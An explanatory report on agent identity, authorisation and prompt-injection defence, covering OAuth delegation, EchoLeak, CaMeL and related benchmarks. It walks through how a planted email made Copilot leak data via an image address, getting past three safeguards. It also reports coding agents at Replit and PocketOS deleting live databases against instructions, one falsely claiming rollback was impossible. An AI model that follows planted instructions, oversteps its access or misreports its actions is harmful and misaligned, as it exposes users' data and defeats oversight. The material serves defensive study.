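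Separate accounts are also hard to maintain when a company has many agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains that employees create agents for particular channels or projects but usually aren't allowed to issue credentials for the systems those agents need. Companies therefore end up using one credential for all their agents, and the log can't show which agent acted. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a short statement of each agent's identity and role. An administrator would set the receiving service to trust that platform once, and the service would then accept new agents without registering each one. The proposal is an early draft, and many sections are unwritten.

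In the third arrangement, the agent has delegated authority, meaning permission to act for a named person or system within stated limits. Its token names both the clerk and the agent. The payment system can then allow only what both are permitted to do, and the log shows both names.

Clinton is wary of this middle option because, he writes, accountability "gets ambiguous" when an agent takes a person's delegated identity into systems that the person isn't watching. A token can record that the clerk started the task and the agent made the payment, but it can't show whether the clerk, the agent's developer or the manager who set its limits should answer for the renewal. The other two arrangements make this question look simpler, mainly because they record less. Whichever arrangement it uses, the company has to decide in advance who is accountable.

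Anthropic has also left open whether agents in general should have their own identity or act as an extension of the user, saying the answer may be "a blend of the two". In the desktop version of Cowork, each session's token gave narrower access than the user had and could be revoked without affecting the user's own access. NIST is more definite. It wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates them.

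| Arrangement | Name in the payment log | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login | Clerk | Everything the clerk can do | Nobody can distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's |
| Service account | Agent | Whatever the company gives the agent | The log doesn't show who asked, and users may gain access through the agent |
| Delegated authority | Clerk and agent | A limited part of the clerk's access | More work to set up; responsibility may still be unclear |

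A blend seems best for the invoice agent. It should always identify itself as the agent, and its token should also name the clerk when a clerk starts the task. When the agent runs on a nightly schedule, no clerk has requested the work, so a narrow service account with a named owner is more accurate than a token that names a clerk.

### Delegation step by step

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete plan for delegation. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft mostly combines existing standards, above all OAuth, which lets a program get limited access to someone's account without learning their password. In OAuth, an authorization server decides whether to grant access and issues tokens. OpenAI, which employs one of the draft's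 six authors, recommends much the same sequence in its guide.

#### Prove which program is running

Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier, written like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`. Anyone could copy this identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties it to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the company's identity system checks evidence about the program, for instance which software is running and on which machine. The agent uses its key to prove to other services that the identifier belongs to it.

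The draft rejects fixed API keys for this purpose because they don't prove who is using them. It also forbids giving the model access to any credentials, a rule that a credential broker can enforce.

This step shows that the request comes from the invoice agent, but not that the agent is doing its job. A planted instruction changes the agent's behaviour without changing the program, so a hijacked agent would normally pass the check.

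#### Bind the task to the person who started it

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server, where the clerk logs in and approves the requested access. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The token's `sub` field identifies the clerk, and its `client_id` field identifies the agent. OpenAI describes a similar "task token", which can also reflect the purpose and limits of the task.

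Someone or something still has to turn "pay this week's approved invoices" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of scope. This gap is serious because the renewal problem can start in that step. If the model does the planning, its plan may include keeping the signing service active, and the agent would then request permission to pay for it. A clerk who sees only a general request for access to payments might well approve it.

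Invoices follow a known procedure, so a company can avoid this by fixing the agent's permissions in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plans for work on agent identity. It treats how to fix permissions in advance for less predictable work as an open question.

#### Exchange the token for a narrower one

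The agent has to read invoices in the accounting system and make payments in another. It shouldn't use one broad token for both. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from January 2020, define how a program can trade one token for another. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the clerk and a token that represents itself, and specifies the service and the permissions it needs. If the server accepts the request, it issues a new token, which might contain the following:

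| Field | Value for the invoice agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The clerk | The person for whom the agent is acting |
| `act` | The invoice agent | The program that is acting |
| `aud` | The payment system | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Pay approved invoices | The permitted type of action |
| `exp` | Five minutes from now | The time when the token expires |

The second token, which represents the agent, is optional in the standard. If a developer leaves it out, the server can't issue a delegation token and can only let the agent impersonate the clerk. The new token may have narrow limits, but it names only the clerk, so the payment log again shows a payment by the clerk.

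The agent should also ask for access to one service at a time, because a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination of permission and service. If the agent asks for "read" and "pay" at both the accounting system and the payment system, it requests four kinds of access when it needs two. The server may refuse such a broad request, but the standard doesn't require it to.

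A token can also record a chain of agents. If the invoice agent hands the task to a procurement agent, the new token can list both. But the standard requires the payment system to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, which is the procurement agent. The invoice agent's name is included only for information. A company that doesn't want the invoice agent to start renewals through the procurement agent therefore has to block the exchange at the authorization server or prevent the two agents from communicating.

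Different types of token may also represent the same relationship differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide the building blocks but no consistent way to show who is acting for whom. For example, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues puts the agent in `client_id`, while the token-exchange standard uses `act`. A company that connects products from several vendors has to check that each product reads the field the others write.

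#### Check again at the resource

A token labeled "pay approved invoices" doesn't prove that a particular invoice was approved, so the payment system still has to look up the invoice and confirm its approval before paying. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which here means enforcing the payment rules in the payment system itself.

A payment may then pass through several smaller services inside that system. If they all forward the agent's access token, an attacker who finds it in a log could use it to make a different payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details and so can't be used to pay a different amount.

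When the agent asks to pay for the renewal, the payment system should refuse until the agent gets new authority. The authorization server should contact a person directly, for example through a notification on their phone, and issue a new token only if that person approves. Auth0 offers a version of this approval step that can show the exact amount and recipient. According to the draft, clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The payment system can't verify that click and would have to rely on the agent's report of it.

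For the renewal, the notification has to go to someone authorized to sign contracts for the company. The clerk's approval wouldn't authorize the renewal. The draft also acknowledges that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to agents that need confirmation halfway through a task. NIST warns of approval fatigue, which attackers already exploit by flooding employees with login prompts until one of them accepts.

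### How settled the standards are

Companies can use token exchange today, since it is an established standard and commercial products such as Auth0's support it. Work specific to agents is less advanced.

| Work | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | A way to trade one token for another and name the acting program | Proposed Standard, with IETF consensus, since January 2020 |
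| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | A plan for combining existing standards for agents | Adopted by an IETF working group and replaced by that group's own draft; not a standard |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Open questions and a possible practical guide | Still gathering comments |

Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026, was an individual submission, which anyone can make. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on identity for software workloads, WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change considerably, even if a product already advertises compliance with it.

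NIST published its paper in February 2026 as a request for comments. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of them and now accepts comments on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI"), still calls the project "potential". If it goes ahead, NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to them. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations, but not unknown agents from outside.

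The NIST paper asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey its intent. The renewal raises both questions. Existing standards let one system send another the details of an agent's authority and intent, but a company still has to write the rule that distinguishes paying an invoice from accepting a contract.

### What short-lived tokens can't prevent

All these proposals favour tokens that expire quickly. Jones and colleagues use lifetimes of one minute and one hour in their examples, and the signed statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. An agent can still do a lot in that time. If it makes one call every two seconds, the number of calls is the lifetime in seconds divided by two:

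| Token lifetime | Calls before it expires |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 150 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |

Reducing the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes cuts the number of calls a thief can make with it by a factor of twelve. But the agent needs only one call to renew the subscription. With a limit of $1,000 per payment and no other rule, 150 calls could move $150,000. A cap on the number or total value of payments would limit that loss more directly than a shorter lifetime.

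Expiry also does little against a hijacked agent that is still running. When its token expires, the agent requests another, and the request looks ordinary because it comes from the right program on behalf of the right clerk. NIST recommends tying tokens to a key that only the agent's program holds. Like a credential broker, this protects against theft but not misuse by the agent itself.

Cancelling the clerk's original token may not help immediately either, because the token-exchange standard doesn't automatically link the old and new tokens. Suppose the agent obtains a payment token that lasts an hour, and the company cancels the original a minute later. Unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation, the payment token remains valid for another 59 minutes, long enough for 1,770 calls.

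Very short lifetimes make an agent more dependent on the authorization server. With five-minute tokens, the agent has to contact the server at least twelve times an hour, and it soon stops working if the server fails. Carleton therefore recommends making the signed statements as short-lived as possible while still keeping systems available.

### Agents that nobody uses any more

If the company switches to a new invoicing system, the clerk may stop using the agent without anyone removing its access. Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents at its customers over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if they received an unverified web request from outside the organisation. Of all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

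These companies may not be typical, and a security vendor has an interest in finding problems. The 60-day figure also includes some agents that are supposed to run once a quarter, so the 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect. Even if that share were half as large at other companies, more than a fifth of enabled agents would be unused. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes these agents' access because "in most companies nobody owns it".

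Short-lived tokens solve only part of this problem. An expired token copied from a log won't work. But if a stranger's web request starts the forgotten invoice agent, the agent can still get a new token as long as its registration is active.

The three identity arrangements also differ in what happens when the clerk leaves the company. If the agent borrows the clerk's login, it should lose access when the company closes the clerk's account, which is an advantage. A service account stays active until someone remembers to disable it. Delegated access can also outlast the clerk, because the token-exchange standard allows refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens when the user is no longer present. The company has to make sure that closing the clerk's account also cancels the refresh token.

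In Carleton's proposal, the platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. The agent loses access once its last statement and the last access token obtained with it have expired. With five-minute statements and one-hour access tokens, that could take up to 65 minutes, long enough for 1,950 calls at the same rate. This is much better than a key that never expires, but someone still has to tell the platform to retire the agent. Carleton also notes that the agent's documents and records will need a new owner.

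Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many systems. It could remove an agent's accounts in the same way once someone decides that the agent is no longer needed. To force that decision, a company could make each agent's registration expire unless its owner renews it, say every six months. An agent that runs once a quarter would keep its access if its owner confirmed that the company still needed it, while an agent without an owner would lose its access when its registration expired.

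## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: which data an agent may combine and send

An agent can send its user's files to an outsider even if it has a named owner, a current registration and no more access than that user. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a flaw that let an attacker cause such a leak just by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

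### How an email could send out internal data

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's context and answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so the search can also return text from strangers.

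Aim's test email touched on many common office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about, say, parental leave. The email told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. Copilot included the image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the information out when it requested that address to load the image.

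Three safeguards failed along the way. A classifier that looks for planted instructions missed the email, which read like instructions to a colleague and never mentioned an AI. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched material from other sites on request. (Files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain in much the same way.)

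Apart from these gaps, the attack used ordinary features that let Copilot read email and files and show pictures. The leak happened because one context combined an outsider's text, the company's private data and a route to the internet.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that users needed to take no action. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Microsoft's statement is some evidence, because the company runs the service and can search its records. Victims would have had little to report, though, because the attacker's email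 could also include an instruction to Copilot not to mention it as a source.

Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If he is right, a customer's only sure protection for about four months was not to use Copilot. Ravia doesn't say which part of the attack path Microsoft closed. Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data takes out. That stops the known attack, but outside text and private data are still in the same context, and someone may find another route.

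People disagree about how new EchoLeak was. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to take data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", saw it as an extended variant of attacks already reported in a dozen products. Both are partly right, because the method was familiar but many earlier attacks, unlike EchoLeak, needed the user to click a link or point the chatbot at a malicious page.

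### Why file permissions didn't help

Copilot read only what its user could read. File permissions control which people may open which files, so if a personnel manager asks about salaries, the system should let Copilot open the salary file. EchoLeak worked even when these permissions were applied correctly. The attacker did not need to open the file, because Copilot opened it on behalf of someone entitled to see it. The attacker's text then determined where the contents went.

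Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". It is another case of the confused deputy, in which an email from outside the organisation led the model to use data that the sender had no right to see.

Tighter permissions would still have reduced the damage. Many companies share internal folders far more widely than they need to, and Copilot might retrieve anything an employee can open. But the personnel manager needs the salary file, so no permission setting could protect it from this attack and still let her work. The company also needs a data boundary, a rule about which information an agent may combine and where it may send the result.

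### Private data, outside text and a way out

Willison's rule is that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published four months later, is wider and more permissive.

| | Willison | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
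| What needs protection | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change something |
| Rule | Avoid the combination entirely | At most two in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises |

Meta applies its rule to an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The developer can stop the attack in any of three ways. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never enters its context. It could run in a test environment with no real mail. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

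An agent's permissions may also change partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent first researches something on the open web with no access to internal systems, then gains that access but loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because a planted instruction from the web may still be in the context. That instruction would become dangerous again if the agent could communicate while holding internal data.

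The rule works only if the list of things that count as communication is complete. Copilot's ability to display an image would be easy to leave out, but Willison explicitly includes loading an image, along with calling another service and offering the user a link to click. He also warns that MCP encourages people to combine connectors from different sources. A vendor can block the ways data can leave its own product, but it can't protect a customer who later adds someone else's web connector.

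Meta's wording covers harm that Willison's leaves out, such as an agent deleting files on a stranger's instructions. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers*, but in a later addition he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe if the agent had no access to private data or sensitive systems. Cline's issue-sorting agent shows why he was right to object, since it endangered the release job without holding any publishing credentials.

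A more practical objection is that useful agents often need all three. The insurance company's support agent has to read a complaint from outside, look up a private case file and write back to the customer. Meta's answer is supervision, but it concedes that some agents, such as those that work in the background, won't fit the rule neatly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also says that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The testers approved dangerous commands in Claude Code, which suggests that this would happen often.

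Filters alone can't close the gap. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Participants in a 500-person competition with a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12. Models have become much more resistant since then, but if an agent has to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, it would be better if its security did not depend on the model recognising the attack.

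### CaMeL: fix the plan, then follow the data

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") lets an agent use private data, read outside text and send messages in the same task. It stops outside text from choosing the agent's steps and checks where each piece of data is going. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind.

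The design uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a plan before either model reads the untrusted material. The plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the untrusted material and extracts the data the plan requires, such as a date or an address. It returns this data to the program as values that the privileged model never sees.

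Willison had proposed this split in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in it, and Willison (2025) explains it using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An employee asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address, and the assistant will send the document to the wrong person while still following the correct steps.

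CaMeL's interpreter, the program that runs the plan, therefore also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that allows or refuses the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

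Suppose Bob wanted a price list, and the company's policy allows an email only if the user typed the address or the recipient may already read everything in the message. The attacker has changed the address in the notes to one at attacker.example.

| Step in the plan | Value | Source label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | The notes | Shared file that outsiders can edit | People at the meeting |
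| Extract Bob's address | bob@attacker.example | The notes | People at the meeting |
| Extract the document's name | "Price list" | The notes | People at the meeting |
| Fetch the document | The price list | Company drive, found through the notes | The employee and the real Bob |
| Send the email | None yet | The policy checks all of the above | The policy refuses |

The employee didn't type this address, and its owner isn't allowed to read the price list, so CaMeL can refuse or ask the employee. If the notes had also contained the instruction "forward the whole inbox", it would have had no effect, because the quarantined model can't call tools and the plan doesn't include that step.

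Without the attack, CaMeL allows the email because Bob already has access to the price list, even though his real address has the same source label as the false one. If the employee had never shared the document with him, CaMeL would have blocked a legitimate request or asked the employee to approve it. How often that happens depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving requests.

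An attacker can still do some harm within the rules. By changing the document's name in the notes, they could make the assistant send Bob a different file that he is also allowed to read. CaMeL would not automatically have stopped EchoLeak either. If an employee asked about parental leave, the plan would be to search, have the quarantined model write an answer, and show it to the employee. The planted instruction could still lead that model to put private data in an image address. The employee is entitled to see the data, so the answer would pass a check on who reads it, and the browser would then send the data out by loading the image. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat loading an outside image as sending a message and give it its own policy.

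### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the benchmark's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the test measured only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

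| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL greatly helped the two models that were easy to hijack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so this test can't show whether CaMeL would help that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in other tests.

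The policies have a bigger downside than the fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies off and on, attempting each of 16 ordinary tasks three times. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | CaMeL's policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
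| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The margins of error on the completion rates exceed 20 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks. But the number of completed tasks fell by almost half for both models, and an agent that fails most of its banking tasks is not much use even if it is safe. Garby and colleagues also cite a separate test in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

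Leaving the policies off would be a mistake for an agent that handles valuable data, even though the fixed plan stopped nearly every attack. In about two-thirds of the banking combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so the fixed plan was certain to stop it. A real attacker who can guess the plan would target the values instead, like the one who changed Bob's address.

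Even a fixed plan can let untrusted text determine which tools the agent uses. Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, and which branches ran depended on the file's contents.

### Repairs and successors in 2026

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a job applicant database to email the data to an outside address. They then asked a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague named Julie a summary of the applicants over Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from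 its user. The messaging agent then planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the attacker.

Every attack that still succeeded in their AgentDojo test worked this way. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data will have some request that lets that data alter another agent's plan. Their repair gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against this version. On a different benchmark, made up of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, and the repair reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

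The labels have gaps too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted once the plan had inserted it into a longer text. They also found that information can leak through lines of code that never run. Suppose a plan marks a customer as rich and then removes the mark if the balance is below a threshold. For a rich customer, the removal never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, even though it reveals something about the balance. An attacker can't write the plan, so exploiting the leak would normally require the privileged model to write a flawed one.

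Their own system, LLMbda, has a computer-checked proof that its labels follow data correctly through any program, including programs that a model writes. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It managed this partly by letting the plan declare in advance that a particular untrusted value may be used for a particular purpose. For example, if a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the details have to come from the website, so the plan can allow them to be used for that payment.

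Both successful attacks exploited that permission. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded a successful attack of this kind, which its designers consider outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. No labelling scheme can distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in a file that the user has told the agent to obey, so the payment system has to check, as with the invoice agent.

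CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, detects some problems earlier than CaMeL does. Suppose a company requires its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks them all before the first tool call. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the privileged model for repair. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Facts that emerge only during the task, such as the actual recipient of an email, still need CaMeL's later check.

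Planning everything in advance is hardest for an agent that operates a screen, because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long plans with branches for whatever might appear. Frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch already in the plan. It is hard to write a policy for clicks, because a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site depending on what is under the pointer.

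The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that tracking data this way slows agents down, which limits its use where people expect quick answers. Ma and Schmid's *SecureClaw* (2026) offers a compromise in which the model plans with short summaries and reference numbers, while a trusted store holds the sensitive originals. To send something, the model proposes a message, and a separate program sends it only if the recipient, contents and other details exactly match what the policy approved. If the policy refuses, the model may receive a suggestion to save a draft instead. On AgentDojo with a small model, this cut successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but also cut ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. The summaries still leak some information by design, and a hijacked model can repeat anything they contain.

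### Coarser boundaries

Many companies will start with simpler controls set from an administrator's page. The most basic is an allowlist of the connectors an agent may use. Clinton explains that in Claude Cowork, an administrator enables a connector for the organisation or for certain roles, and each user then authorises it for their own account. He points out that by choosing connectors, the administrator also decides which data the agent can reach. Administrators can also remove individual actions, so that an agent can read a calendar but not delete events.

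An allowlist works well for stopping employees from connecting an agent to an unapproved file-sharing site, but it does much less to control data that moves between approved connectors. If the list includes both email and the company's files, an agent can read a stranger's message, open a contract and put the contract in a reply. EchoLeak required no unusual connector because Microsoft's own services supplied Copilot with the outside text, the private data and the means of sending it out.

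Clinton also recommends separating corporate data from production data and keeping agents' connectors on the corporate side. Corporate data includes email, documents and chat, while production data sits in the live systems that serve customers. Any information that has to cross should pass through data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive content. This separation keeps a hijacked office assistant away from the customer database, but it doesn't protect contracts, salaries and legal advice, which are usually corporate data and are what EchoLeak put at risk. DLP software is also better at recognising a card number than a confidential paragraph.

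For a personal agent that handles email and also reads web search results, Clinton suggests a draft-only rule, under which the agent can write messages but a person must review them before they leave the company. The reviewer can catch a wrong recipient or an attachment that doesn't belong, which automated rules often miss. GitHub's staged writes apply a similar delay to code and comments. The draft-only rule covers only email, so it doesn't prevent the leak through web search that the insurance company's reviewer could not see.

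| Boundary | What it limits | Leak it leaves open | Effect on EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector allowlist | The services an agent can use | Data moving between approved services | None if email and files are both approved |
| Corporate and production data kept apart | Access to live systems | Email, contracts and personnel files | None |
| Drafts that a person must send | Email without review | Searches, images and careless reviewers | None, because no email has to leave |
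| Labels and policies, as in CaMeL | Where each value may go | Wrong labels, loose policies and false content | Stops it only if loading an image counts as sending |

For an agent with a narrow job, a company can get much of CaMeL's benefit by combining these controls with a few fixed restrictions. The insurance company could turn off web search, block outside images wherever the agent's answers are displayed, and allow the support agent to write drafts only to the address in the customer's file. This would close the routes through which a stranger's text could cause the agent to send data elsewhere. But if the customer is the attacker, the address in the file is the attacker's own, and a reviewer might miss another customer's details in a long letter. The company therefore still has to limit the agent to that customer's records.

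## Replit: a coding agent with write access to a live database

Rules about where data may go don't stop an agent from destroying it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a service that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database without any attacker involved. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing how far he could get without a developer.

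### A freeze that existed only in the chat

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows the posts Lemkin wrote during the project. On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted his database during a freeze on all changes. He said he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, some database queries had returned no results, and the agent then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

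When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and run commands without permission. This explanation, which Fortune (2025) reported as an admission, is poor evidence of the cause. A model generates an explanation of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, from its context, which by then presumably included Lemkin's complaints. As The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what led to the deletion.

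The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie but also offers a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit's quick-start guide already described how to roll back a database. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. If an agent deletes a company's data, the company should ask the provider, rather than the agent, about recovery.

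The Stack doubts that a quickly built test project counts as "production". That doubt is fair when judging the harm, since Lemkin recovered his data, but Replit offered the same set-up to people who meant to run businesses on it.

In that set-up, the preview and live versions of an app shared one database, which SaaStr says it had never suspected. Every experiment therefore ran on the live records. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the database. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke a new one. To enforce a freeze, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's write permission until the freeze ended.

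### Replit's repairs

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Within days, the company began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and promised a planning mode, in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. At first, developers had to move changes into the production database by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

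By December 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent cannot modify the production database. It can read a copy that Replit keeps up to date, so it can still investigate faults that appear only with real data. The agent's work can reach the live database only when a user publishes a new version of an app. Replit then applies any changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, to the live one. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a converted copy, and waits for approval. The user still has to read the warnings, because Replit drops the data in a column the agent has renamed unless the user confirms that it is a rename.

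This protection covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user stored the password to an outside database in the app's settings, the agent's code could presumably use it. Some older apps also shared a database with other people's copies of them, because copying an app also copied its database address. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

The agent's checkpoints now restore only the development database. For live data, Replit keeps a continuous history, seven days long by default, and anyone with permission to edit the app can restore the database to any second in that period. Customers can switch the history off to save money. If nobody notices a mistake for eight days, customers can recover the earlier data only if they have paid for a longer history or kept daily backups.

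### PocketOS: a token that crossed the boundary

Separate environments did not protect PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

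The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage domain names, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway stored its ordinary backups of the volume in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

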